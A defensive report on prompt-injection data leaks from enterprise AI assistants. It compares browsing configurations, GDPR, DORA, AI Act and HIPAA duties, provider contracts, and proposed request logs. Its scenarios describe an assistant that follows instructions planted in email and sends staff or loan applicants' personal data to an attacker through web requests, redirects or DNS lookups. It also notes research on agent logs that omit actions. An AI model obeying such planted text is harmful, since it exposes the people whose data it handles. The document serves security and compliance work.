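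For office work, the Claude Desktop configuration where the employer chooses the model provider may be more practical. The company can have its own server handle every web fetch instead of the employee's device, which gives it a single place to log and filter the pages Claude opens. That server needs its own careful rules, because the app's list of allowed hosts doesn't apply to it and it could reach internal systems. The company can also connect its own search server, though the model provider still sees the search terms.

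### Using the employee's own browser

The easiest way to make the request visible to the company is to let the agent browse on Tom's laptop, where the company's gateway and endpoint monitoring can record it. Neither would normally show whether Tom or the agent had opened the page.

OpenAI tried routing agent browsing through the customer's network with Atlas, a browser whose activity never reached OpenAI's compliance logs. It withdrew Atlas in July 2026, after ten months, and moved some of the agent features to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). *ChatGPT en Chrome* (Fernandez, 2026) explains that the extension works in the employee's existing Chrome profile, with its cookies, open sessions and other extensions.

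That is convenient because Tom doesn't have to sign in to anything again, but it also means planted instructions could direct the agent to the payroll system or anything else he has open. PromptArmor gives the example of a clinic with patient records open in the browser, which Claude's extension can reach with the user's credentials unless a strict blocklist prevents it. OpenAI's cloud browser can't use the accounts open on Tom's laptop unless he signs in to them in the cloud browser.

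An attacker may not need a hostile website either. The agent could paste Marta's address into a shared document on a site the company trusts, and the activity would look like ordinary work in the gateway's records.

Administrators can restrict browsing by AI agents. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* says employees cannot override an administrator's restrictions with their own approvals. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of allowed sites. Its help pages are inconsistent about whether the Chrome extension is on or off by default for Enterprise customers, so an administrator should check the setting.

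Anthropic lets owners turn off web search for Cowork while leaving the built-in browser on. If this also removes the server-side web fetch tool, as it should, most of Claude's web requests would come from the employee's machine. Code that Claude runs in a cloud session could still contact sites from Anthropic's servers if the customer's settings allow it.

### A choice for Tom's company

Suppose HR gives its assistant 300 mail tasks a week. For 240 of them, the assistant needs only the mail itself or web pages that rarely change. For the other 60, it needs a current page, such as a professional register.

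| Option | Request to an outside site | What can still bypass the company's tools | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access off | None from web tools | Connected apps, code | No web pages |
| Allowed sites, enforced by the provider | Listed sites only, unseen by the company | Redirects, shared hosts | Unlisted sites |
| Lockdown Mode | None from browsing | Connected apps, Codex | Fresh pages, deep research, agent mode |
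| AgentCore browser through the company's proxy | Full address, with TLS inspection | Domains exempt from the proxy, other tools | Building and running an agent |
| Claude Code on company runners | Full address, with TLS inspection | Anthropic's web search, connectors | Engineers' time, running code on company machines |
| Employee's browser | Full address, with TLS inspection | Searches and fetches by the provider | Agent can use signed-in accounts |

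The employee's browser is a poor choice for HR staff, who are often signed in to systems full of personal data. Claude Code is meant for programmers.

Lockdown Mode suits the 240 tasks. The administrator would give HR staff a Lockdown Mode role, let the mail app read mail but not send it, and remove any app the team doesn't need. An attacker who planted instructions could still make a summary wrong but would have few ways to get data out.

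For the other 60, Tom could use a second assistant that can open live pages but has no connected apps and no memory of earlier conversations. He would read the mail summary in the first assistant, then type his question into the second. A malicious page could then get only what he typed, so he should leave out anything the search doesn't need. If the summary included a link from the attacker's email and Tom clicked it, the request would come from his laptop, where the company's gateway could log or block it. The company would have to set up the second assistant in a separate workspace or buy it from another provider, because the Lockdown Mode role would apply to every chat Tom has in the first workspace.

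If switching between the assistants takes two minutes per task, HR spends two hours a week switching for its 60 tasks. An agent that browses through the company's own proxy might take an engineer about four hours a week to maintain, on top of the time needed to build it. The company would therefore need more than 120 such tasks a week before building its own agent saved any time.

The company might still build its own browsing tool sooner if a task needs mail and live pages in the same conversation, for example to compare 50 applicants' emails with a register that changes daily. The proxy should then allow only that register and the few other sites the task requires. The company's software would also fetch the mail, so those requests could go through the same proxy and appear in its log.

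## Legal and contractual duties to log, disclose and notify

None of the main laws in Europe and the United States or the providers' standard contracts clearly requires a provider to log every address an assistant opens and give the customer the list. Some of these laws and contracts could still help Tom's company get the address and time of one request after it suspects a leak.

### European data protection law

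Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Tom's company is the controller. OpenAI and Anthropic accept the role of processor in their agreements with business customers.

Article 32 requires both the provider and Tom's company to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, such as encryption and regular testing. It does not mention logs, but a regulator could decide that adequate security for an agent that reads mail and opens web pages includes a record of those pages. The provider could then comply by keeping the record for its own security team, without showing it to Tom's company.

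Article 28 is more useful to the customer because it sets the minimum terms of the contract. The processor must act only on the customer's documented instructions, help the customer meet its duties on security and breaches, allow audits, and supply the information needed to show that it has complied. Tom's company could argue that nobody instructed the provider to send Marta's address to a stranger, and that the company needs the address and time of the request to check whether the provider followed its instructions. The provider could answer that the company turned on browsing and Tom asked the assistant to check details online. No court seems to have settled this.

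Under Article 28, the processor's duty to help with breaches also depends on what information it has. If the provider never stored the address, or deleted it after a week, it cannot supply it.

Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach. According to Bird & Bird's *Personal data breaches and notification*, this duty has no exemptions, so a provider must report even a breach it considers minor. The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

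The controller's notification has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the response. It does not have to include the address or time of any request. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

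### A flaw without proof of a leak

Security researchers often find a flaw before anyone knows whether an attacker has used it. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security "leading to" events such as unauthorised disclosure, as quoted in lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. A flaw that could have exposed data meets that definition only if it did expose some. According to Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, the controller has 72 hours to notify the supervisory authority once it is sufficiently certain that the incident has affected personal data.

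The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives a similar example in its guidelines on breach notification. A web hosting company finds an error that lets users see each other's account details. The company must notify the affected customers. But if there is no evidence that anyone exploited the error, the Board says a notifiable breach may not have occurred, though the company may have failed in its duty to keep the data secure.

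On that reading, OpenAI probably did not have to tell customers about ShadowLeak during the about seven weeks before it fixed the flaw, because Radware's test proved that the attack worked but not that anyone had suffered a breach.

A provider must therefore notify a customer if it searches its records and finds that customer's data in a request to an attacker, but it has nothing to report if it never searches. Under the GDPR's introductory text, organisations should have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, so a provider that chose not to look might be violating Article 32. A customer would find that hard to prove from outside.

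Suppose the company has found six conversations in which ChatGPT read a planted email and used its browser, but cannot tell where the browser went. It has a strong suspicion, though perhaps not yet "sufficient certainty". Under the guidelines, it can first carry out a short investigation, and there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. *Notification of data breaches*, a page from the Greek regulator (HDPA), also covers notifications that a company sends before it has all the facts. If the company cannot get an answer from its provider, it is probably safer to notify early and correct the notification later.

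### EU rules for banks and insurers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other EU financial firms since January 2025. It mostly binds the firms themselves, which must put certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists terms on incident notification, access to data, audits and cooperation with regulators.

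Article 30 requires every such contract to oblige the supplier to help when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a "critical or important function", such as lending, the firm must also have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights are probably the best legal basis for demanding the address and time of a request that leaked data. However, the supplier can only show records it has kept, and the parties may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A log of requests from shared servers might well contain other customers' data.

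DORA's technical rules require financial firms to log activity on their own systems, including network traffic. A bank could comply fully and still have no log entry for a request that an AI agent made from its provider's data centre.

In July 2026, the EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, a statement on risks from the most capable AI models. It suggests "comprehensive logging and behavioural monitoring", but only as an example, in an annex that adds no new requirements. The statement is mainly about attackers who use AI rather than a bank's own assistant leaking data.

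EU supervisors can examine some technology companies directly under DORA. They had designated 19 companies as critical suppliers (Sikder, 2026, *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*). That first list, from November 2025, included Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Direct supervision might improve a supplier's logging, but it does not entitle a bank to the supplier's records of the bank's own incident.

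Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has gone into more detail on AI, in guidance that Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* dates to 18 December 2025. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding. A summary on Mondaq mentions clear contract terms on audit rights, access rights and incident reporting, as well as logging in proportion to how critical the system is. A German bank would need a good reason to ignore the guidance, but could follow it without getting a list of the pages its assistant opened.

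### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to apply the rules.

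Most office assistants will probably fall outside the high-risk category even then, because classification depends on what a system is used for. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses covered. An assistant that ranks job applicants would therefore probably qualify, though one that summarises Tom's mail is unlikely to.

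Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. If Tom's company started using a general assistant to rank applicants, it could become responsible for the system's logging, even though OpenAI or Anthropic would still run the computers that open web pages. The original provider would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

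Even where Article 12 applies, it does not explicitly require logs to include the address of each outgoing request. A regulator could interpret "events" to include these requests and their addresses, or a technical standard could define the term that way, since a record of a request to an attacker's site would help identify a risk. A separate rule requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to customers.

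### United States

The security rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, binds hospitals, health insurers and the suppliers that handle health data for them. They must have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. The requirement applies to an AI provider once it handles such data for a hospital, and a log of outgoing requests would be a natural way to comply. However, the rule does not list the fields a log needs or entitle the hospital to a copy.

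HIPAA's reporting rules are stricter than the GDPR's in one respect, because a supplier must report to the hospital any security incident it becomes aware of, including failed attempts. If someone obtains or discloses health data without permission, the law presumes a breach unless an assessment shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The supplier then has up to 60 days to notify the hospital, which must tell affected patients what happened and when. The hospital might therefore learn the date of a leak without learning the web address involved.

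A hospital also has to check that its contract covers the feature it is using. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bans customers from processing health information without a signed healthcare addendum, and says that some services are not designed for it even with one. A hospital that chooses Anthropic's HIPAA configuration may have fewer transcripts to consult after a leak.

A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, required federal agencies to log specified events and keep most logs for 12 months in searchable form and another 18 months in storage. That would be long enough to investigate either of Radware's attacks. But the memorandum was addressed to agencies, so an agency whose assistant browses from a provider's data centre would have to get the records from the provider.

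Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would care about it. The rule covers systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so a leak from an AI provider could count. The theft of one employee's address would almost never be material. Even for a large leak, the company would describe the incident's nature, scope and timing but would not have to publish a web address.

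### What the contracts promise

Most of a business customer's privacy rights are in the data processing addendum, the part of the contract in which the provider accepts its duties as a processor. The table compares Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) with OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for notifying the customer of a breach | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours of becoming aware | Without undue delay |
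| What counts as a breach | A breach of "Anthropic's security" that exposes the customer's personal data | A breach of security that exposes personal data handled by OpenAI or its suppliers |
| Help after a breach | Reasonable cooperation, plus numbers of people and records where possible | Reasonable assistance |
| Customer audits | Once in 12 months, or more often if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it | Once a year, to the extent the law requires |
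| Access to logs of the assistant's web requests | No specific right | No specific right |

In a case like Tom's, the parties could disagree over the words "Anthropic's security". Nobody broke into Anthropic's systems. An assistant with valid access to the mailbox read an email and opened a web page, as Anthropic designed it to do. Tom's company could reply that Anthropic's safeguards failed and that Anthropic's computer sent the data. OpenAI's wording is less open to this dispute because it does not specify whose security must fail. The GDPR's definition does not either, and Article 33 binds a processor whatever the contract says.

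OpenAI asks more of its suppliers on incident reporting than it promises its customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to report an "actual or suspected" incident within 48 hours. If OpenAI promised customers the same, they might learn of a suspected leak before it was confirmed.

An audit would be a slow way to get the address of one request. Anthropic requires both sides to agree on the scope and start date first. The audit is meant to check Anthropic's controls and its compliance with the addendum. Where the law permits, OpenAI can offer a summary of an outside auditor's report instead. That report might show that OpenAI keeps security logs, but it would not include Tom's conversation.

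Anthropic promises to record what its employees do in its systems and to keep security-related logs for "appropriate timeframes", which could mean a month or several years. Neither promise mentions the pages Claude opens or entitles the customer to a copy of the logs.

In its data protection addendum, Microsoft commits to logging access to systems containing customer data, including the time and relevant activity, or to letting the customer do so. The addendum does not cover Copilot's Bing queries. For financial firms, *DORA contract mapping* introduces a document that matches Microsoft's contracts to each term DORA requires.

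### Promises and descriptions

The details that matter most to an investigator, such as OpenAI's 30 days of compliance logs or Anthropic's six years of activity records, come from help pages and technical documentation. The contracts are much vaguer. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Enterprise administrators "may be able to" access logs of their users' activity. That wording would allow OpenAI to remove a field or an entire log.

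Documentation can still have some legal force. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI guaranteed that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation listed a log field that was always empty, a customer could claim a breach of contract. But OpenAI could change the documentation. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI had to notify the customer, who could then cancel but could not insist on keeping the old log. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so a customer would need to check whether these clauses remain.

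Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offers the service "as is", without a similar guarantee, and lets Anthropic change the terms on 30 days' notice. But Anthropic can amend its data processing addendum only as far as changes in the law require, and can update its security measures only if this does not materially weaken them overall. A customer that needs a particular record would therefore be safer with a signed contract that requires it than with the current help page.

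### Who is responsible for apps and agents

Both providers disclaim responsibility for other companies' services. Anthropic says it is not responsible for third-party features and tells users in its documentation to review each connector's privacy policy before connecting. OpenAI states in its service terms that customers use apps at their own risk and that it is not responsible for data after sending it to an app it does not own.

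These clauses fit a leak by a badly run app better than they fit Tom's case. The mail connector worked as intended, and the provider's own browsing tool sent Marta's address to the attacker. No one at the company had approved the attacker's website as an app.

OpenAI could rely on broader clauses. The May 2025 agreement excludes liability for security failures caused by customer content or third-party content, and ConductAtlas quotes the same exclusion from OpenAI's business terms. A planted email could be either. For dots and related agents, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Tom's company could argue that an agent following an attacker's instructions was not acting on the company's behalf. OpenAI could reply that the same terms require customers to supervise their agents. It is unclear who would win.

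The amounts a customer could recover are also small compared with the possible damage. Anthropic limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost business. If Tom's company pays Anthropic $200,000 a year, it could recover at most that amount. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 for claims about beta features, which include several that would help a company monitor Claude, such as self-hosted sandboxes. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar 12-month limit, with an exception for gross negligence.

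Under another of its terms, Anthropic may keep inputs, outputs and other usage data from what it calls "Covered Models" for safety reviews, even if the customer has zero data retention. This could help an investigation, because Anthropic might still have a conversation that the customer thinks was not kept. The terms do not require Anthropic to keep the data for any particular period or to share it.

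### A leak at a Frankfurt bank

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses ChatGPT Enterprise to summarise loan applications that arrive by email. One email contains instructions planted by an attacker. While summarising the day's mail, the assistant follows them and sends the names, addresses and incomes of 40 applicants to the attacker's server in a series of web requests. The requests come from OpenAI's data centre, so the bank's logs don't record them.

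The table shows how the deadlines would work if OpenAI later found the requests in its own records. The dates are in 2026.

| Time | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 3 Nov, 9:15 | The assistant sends the data | None yet, because nobody knows |
| Mon 9 Nov | A researcher reports the flaw to OpenAI | Probably no GDPR duty to notify customers without evidence of a leak |
| Mon 16 Nov, 10:00 | OpenAI finds the requests in its records | OpenAI must notify the bank without undue delay |
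| Tue 17 Nov, 10:00 | OpenAI notifies the bank | The bank's deadlines start |
| Wed 18 Nov, 10:00 | 24 hours later | Latest time for a first DORA report to BaFin, if the incident is major |
| Fri 20 Nov, 10:00 | 72 hours later | GDPR deadline for notifying the data protection regulator |
| Thu 3 Dec | 30 days after the leak | OpenAI's compliance logs for that day expire |

Anthropic's addendum would have required the provider to notify the bank by 10:00 on 18 November at the latest. OpenAI's addendum sets no fixed deadline, but a day's delay would probably be acceptable.

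The DORA deadline is the tightest. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Forty applicants are far too few to make an incident major based on the number of people affected, but the criteria also include malicious access to systems that support critical services, if that access may lead to data loss. Whether an email that misleads an assistant counts as malicious access is debatable, and the bank would have about a day to decide.

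The GDPR decision is easier. Names, addresses and incomes in the hands of a criminal clearly put the applicants at risk, so the bank has to notify the regulator. If the bank judges the risk to be high, for example because the attacker could impersonate the bank, it must tell the applicants too.

In its notice, OpenAI might say only that a third party had received data from about 40 people. That could be enough for the first notifications. But if the incident is major, the bank also owes BaFin a final report explaining the root cause, and it would struggle to write one without knowing what the assistant requested and when. It can ask OpenAI for these details under Article 28 of the GDPR and the incident-help clause that DORA requires. If the assistant supports lending, which is probably a critical function, the bank's contract should also include an unrestricted right of access and inspection.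 OpenAI's standard addendum allows only one audit a year, so the bank would need an additional agreement, like the one described in DeepL's *DORA Addendum*, which the translation company combines with its main contract and data processing terms.

The AI Act would not help with this leak, because its high-risk rules are more than a year from taking effect. Even then, summarising applications might not count as a high-risk use. Using the assistant to score applicants probably would, and the bank might then be responsible for the logs itself.

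Suppose OpenAI fixes the flaw but never searches its records. The researcher publishes the attack on 11 January 2027, and the bank finds the planted email the same day. The bank's mail records show that ChatGPT opened the email and the 40 applications on 3 November. OpenAI's compliance logs for that day expired more than a month ago, so unless the bank kept a copy, it cannot confirm that the assistant used its browser.

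The bank now has to decide whether it is certain enough to notify. It can ask OpenAI to search for requests to the domain in the email, and OpenAI would have to give reasonable assistance. If OpenAI still has the records, the search could show within a day whether there was a leak. If it has deleted them, the bank may have to notify the regulator, and perhaps write to 40 people, about a leak that neither company can confirm.

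## What records providers should supply

A log of the time and full address of each request would show the Frankfurt bank whether its applicants' data had leaked. Apart from the attacker, only the provider can keep that log, because its computers made the requests.

### Who should keep the record

A provider needs the full address to open a page, so it can record the address without extra inspection. OpenAI already gives developers who ask a list of every address consulted, and Anthropic includes web fetch calls in Cowork transcripts.

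Storing the records would cost little. If a company starts 10,000 agent runs a day, each run opens 30 pages, and each page produces a 1 kB record, the records take up 300 MB a day, or 54 GB over six months. Storing 54 GB at 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost about a dollar a month. A secure system for searching the records would cost far more, but a provider could spread that cost over all its customers.

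Tom's company bears most of the loss. It may have to notify a regulator and Marta, and its contract limits what it can recover. The provider has little commercial reason to keep a record that might reveal a leak it would have to report. A large bank could perhaps negotiate for the record, but a smaller company would probably have to accept the standard terms.

On the other hand, Tom's company connected the mailbox and allowed the same people to browse the web. It could have given HR a Lockdown Mode role or bought a plan with fuller logs. It also knows its business better than the provider does, so it can better judge whether a request containing someone's home address is a leak or a delivery check an employee asked for. Every customer would pay for the log through their subscription, including the many who would never open it.

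These are good reasons to hold customers responsible for setting permissions and reviewing what their assistants do, but weaker reasons for a provider to withhold the record, because a company cannot review requests it cannot see. A sensible division would be for the provider to record every outgoing request and make the records available, and for the customer to decide what the assistant may reach and to collect and check the records.

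### The Storm-0558 intrusion

Microsoft's customers faced a similar dispute in 2023 over whether they should pay extra for security logs. In May and June that year, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US body of government and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents.

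The group had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the group use it to open business mailboxes too.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, the same log that would show Tom's company which emails ChatGPT opened. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual mailbox access. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

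Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log. Microsoft turned it on for them after the discovery but could not supply earlier entries, because it had not collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders' access to its data dated from 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the log too.

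In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers on the standard audit service would get detailed email access logs and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The intrusion probably hastened the change, but the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had been working with Microsoft on it for over a year. In 2024, CISA announced that the logs were becoming available to all federal civilian agencies that used Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence.

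The Board published its findings that spring, concluding that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It wrote of charging extra for detailed security logs, "This course of business should stop." It recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own, supply those logs free and keep them for at least six months by default.

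### Where the comparison fails

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended logs of access to data. Taken literally, this recommendation would give Tom's company a record of the assistant opening Marta's email, but not of the web request that sent her address to the attacker.

In 2023, Microsoft could also fix the problem by giving more customers a log it already sold. Anthropic is closer to that position than OpenAI is, because it already produces Cowork transcripts but supplies them only to Enterprise customers. OpenAI may have to build an export of uncited pages, and nobody outside the company knows how much work that would take.

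A request log would also be less useful for detection than MailItemsAccessed was for the State Department. The intruders' access to mailboxes looked unusual, whereas ChatGPT reads Tom's mail every day and routinely opens unfamiliar websites. A company would more often use the log to confirm a suspected leak than to discover a new one. Free logs would also be of little use to a company without staff to analyse them. Even the State Department relied on three years of experience to write its rules, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail.

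Storm-0558 also had victims, while nobody has identified any for ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent. Without a record of each request, though, nobody can rule them out. A provider could fairly argue that demonstrations alone do not justify an expensive duty, but one record per request costs little.

Microsoft's search for victims is a better precedent. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, it knew that anyone still using the key was an intruder, which helped it search its logs for intruder activity across all its customers. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. A provider that learns of a flaw like ShadowLeak could search its request records for the attack's pattern, then tell each customer what it found and how far back the records went. A duty to keep records would therefore work best with a duty to search them.

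### A minimal record

The table sets out a record that would answer the main questions about Tom's task. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the leaking request | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 9:15:42, seventh request in the session | Puts requests in order |
| User | Tom's account | Identifies whose data was at risk |
| Session and prompt | Identifiers shared with the conversation and app logs | Avoids matching by time alone |
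| Tool | Web fetch | Shows which control to examine |
| Full address | The attacker's domain, then the encoded name and street | Shows where the data went and what it was |
| Redirects | None | Shows the final destination |
| Bytes sent | 412 | Limits how much one request could carry |
| Result | Page returned | Shows whether the site answered |
| Prompting content | Identifiers of Tom's prompt and the emails read | Helps find the planted instructions |

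The sequence number matters when an attacker spells out data through the order of visits. With ZombieAgent, for example, an investigator would count the visits to estimate how many characters had leaked. The byte count is more useful when an agent fills in a form, because the form can carry Marta's details while the page's address looks harmless.

The record should include failed requests too. A site can log the address it receives and then return an error, so the provider would see a failure even though the attacker had the data.

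Customers need to know when the provider blocks a request, but a detailed reason could help attackers. An attacker could buy a business account, try different requests and read the explanations. The provider could record only "blocked" and withhold the rule that triggered the block, but attackers could still learn a lot by watching which requests reach their own server.

The last field is the hardest to fill because the provider cannot say for certain which sentence led to a request, but it can list what the model had read by then. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a similar example, a log entry that links a tool call to a session, the agent's plan and the permission it used. Anthropic could probably go further for web fetch. Its software already has to check that the address has appeared in the conversation, so it could also record where it appeared.

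Identifiers also keep the record small, because it does not have to repeat whole emails or pages. At $5 per gigabyte, loading 300 MB a day into a SIEM would cost the company about $550 a year. Collecting everything would cost far more. The White House budget office (OMB) memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded the 2021 logging rules for federal agencies, partly because keeping "vast quantities" of data without a clear use had proved too costly for most agencies.

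### Protecting the addresses

A log of full web addresses could contain the data that the attacker stole, so others could steal it from the log. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete agent log is "a high-value target".

The provider could instead store a hash of each address, a short fingerprint that cannot be turned directly back into the original text. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes signed records containing hashes of the request that a system authorised and the request it sent. Such a record could prove that nobody had altered a copy of the request.

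An investigator who has only the fingerprint of a web address would have to guess the whole address, including any random characters the attacker added. But if the address follows a simple pattern, a thief who stole the log could try 10,000 employees' names and streets in well under a second. Adding a secret key to the fingerprint calculation would stop the thief from testing guesses, but the company still could not read what was sent.

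Encryption with a key the customer holds would work better. The provider would leave the domain readable and encrypt the rest of the address so that only the customer could decrypt it. The provider could then search every customer's records for a hostile domain without being able to read Marta's stored details. It would still see the full address when it makes the request, and a customer that lost its key would lose the evidence.

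The records could also expose employees' private lives, since an address might show that someone had asked the assistant about a divorce lawyer or a medical condition. A company that inspects web traffic can already see such addresses when employees browse on their laptops, but for other companies this would be new surveillance. Security staff could start with only the time, domain and byte count, and a second person could have to approve decrypting the addresses from a particular session. The company should log each decryption.

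Deleting records sooner would better protect employees, but it would also erase evidence. Radware published ShadowLeak 92 days after first reporting it to OpenAI, and ZombieAgent after 104 days. By the day of publication, a 90-day log would have lost the first two days after the ShadowLeak report and the first two weeks after the ZombieAgent report. A six-month log would have covered both periods. OMB now requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

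The provider could supply such a log even to customers with zero data retention, who do not want it to keep their content, by sending each record straight to the customer's server and then deleting its own copy. Cowork already sends OpenTelemetry events to customers in this way. If the customer's server were down, the record would be lost unless the provider held it briefly, perhaps for 24 hours. The provider also could not search old requests when someone discovered a flaw, so it would have to give customers the attack's pattern and let them search their own records.

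### Recording at the tool and at the network edge

The provider could make the record in the browsing tool or at the edge of its network, where traffic leaves for the internet. The tool can link each request to its session and has the full address before encryption. It would record only the requests it handles, so it would miss a connection made by code.

Equipment at the edge of the provider's network can log connections from every program that sends traffic through it. But the browsing software has usually encrypted the request before it reaches that equipment, which can then record only the destination and the amount of data unless the provider decrypts its own traffic. Many customers' requests also leave from the same addresses, so the provider would have to label each connection with a session identifier to link it to a particular user.

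| Leak | Record made by the browsing tool | Record made at the network edge |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's details in a web address | Full address | Destination and size; full address only with decryption |
| Redirect to the attacker's site | Only if the tool records each redirect | A connection to each site |
| DNS lookups by code, as Check Point demonstrated | Missed | Lookups, if the provider logs DNS; the session may be missing |
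| Files sent through the provider's own upload service | Missed | Probably missed, if the traffic stays inside |
| Data passed between two customers' containers | Missed | Missed |
| Image loaded by the user's browser | Missed | Missed, though the customer's gateway may record it |

The provider should keep both the tool's record of requests and the network edge's record of connections, and compare them. If the tool recorded 41 requests in a session and the network edge recorded 43 connections, someone should explain the two extra connections. Redirects and images on a page would account for many differences, so software would have to filter these out first.

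A signature cannot replace this comparison. Zhao (2026) shows why in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, with a proof about two possible histories. Suppose an agent makes three requests in one history and four in the other, but its log omits the fourth. The two logs are identical and both signatures are valid, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history occurred. To confirm that the log is complete, an auditor needs a record that someone else made.

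*Hearsay* (2026) tested this problem on the software that runs AI agents. In all 16 agent frameworks it examined, that software alone wrote the record. The best of the AI models and people who read the records noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. A second record of what passed between the software and the model let the researchers find omissions and additions. According to Zhao, the second record exposed all 28 changes in one test, while a chain of hashes over the software's own log exposed none. But the second record would not catch a DNS leak, because it covers messages to and from the model, not network traffic.

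The provider would still produce both records. Comparing them could reveal accidental gaps, like OpenAI's missing audit events, but a provider that wanted to hide a leak could alter both. Tom's company can check the mailbox read against its mail service's own record, but the only record of the web request outside the provider is on the attacker's server. A customer that does not trust its provider would have to either route browsing through its own proxy or have an independent auditor inspect the network records.

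### Proposed standards

OpenTelemetry has conventions for naming the fields in records of AI agents' activity. *Manual instrumentation*, a guide from the log-analysis vendor Axiom, lists fields for the conversation, the agent and the tool's arguments, to be filled in "when available". The arguments of a web fetch call would include the web address. OpenTelemetry's conventions for ordinary web requests also include the full address, and a provider could link the two kinds of record with a shared identifier.

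The conventions would make different providers' logs easier to compare, but they do not require providers to give customers a log. They are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists their status as "Development", and Greptime (2026) reports changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. One earlier design recorded a separate event for every message, which produced a large number of hard-to-search entries in long conversations.

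The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is considering firmer requirements. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that an IETF working group adopted and replaced with its own version in September. One of its six authors works at OpenAI. The July draft (IETF, 2026) requires tamper-evident audit logs that record at least seven kinds of information, including the agent, the user, the tool or resource, the action and the time.

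A provider could meet that minimum without recording what data the agent sent. Zhao points out that the list includes the action requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. For Tom's task, an entry could show that the agent used web fetch at 9:15 with permission but omit the URL containing Marta's details. The draft also has no fields for redirects or bytes sent.

The security organisation OWASP asks for something closer to the minimal record. Its AI verification standard, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), calls for logs of "security-critical proactive actions" that include the action's parameters. For a web fetch, those parameters include the page's address, but a provider might not class opening a page as security-critical.

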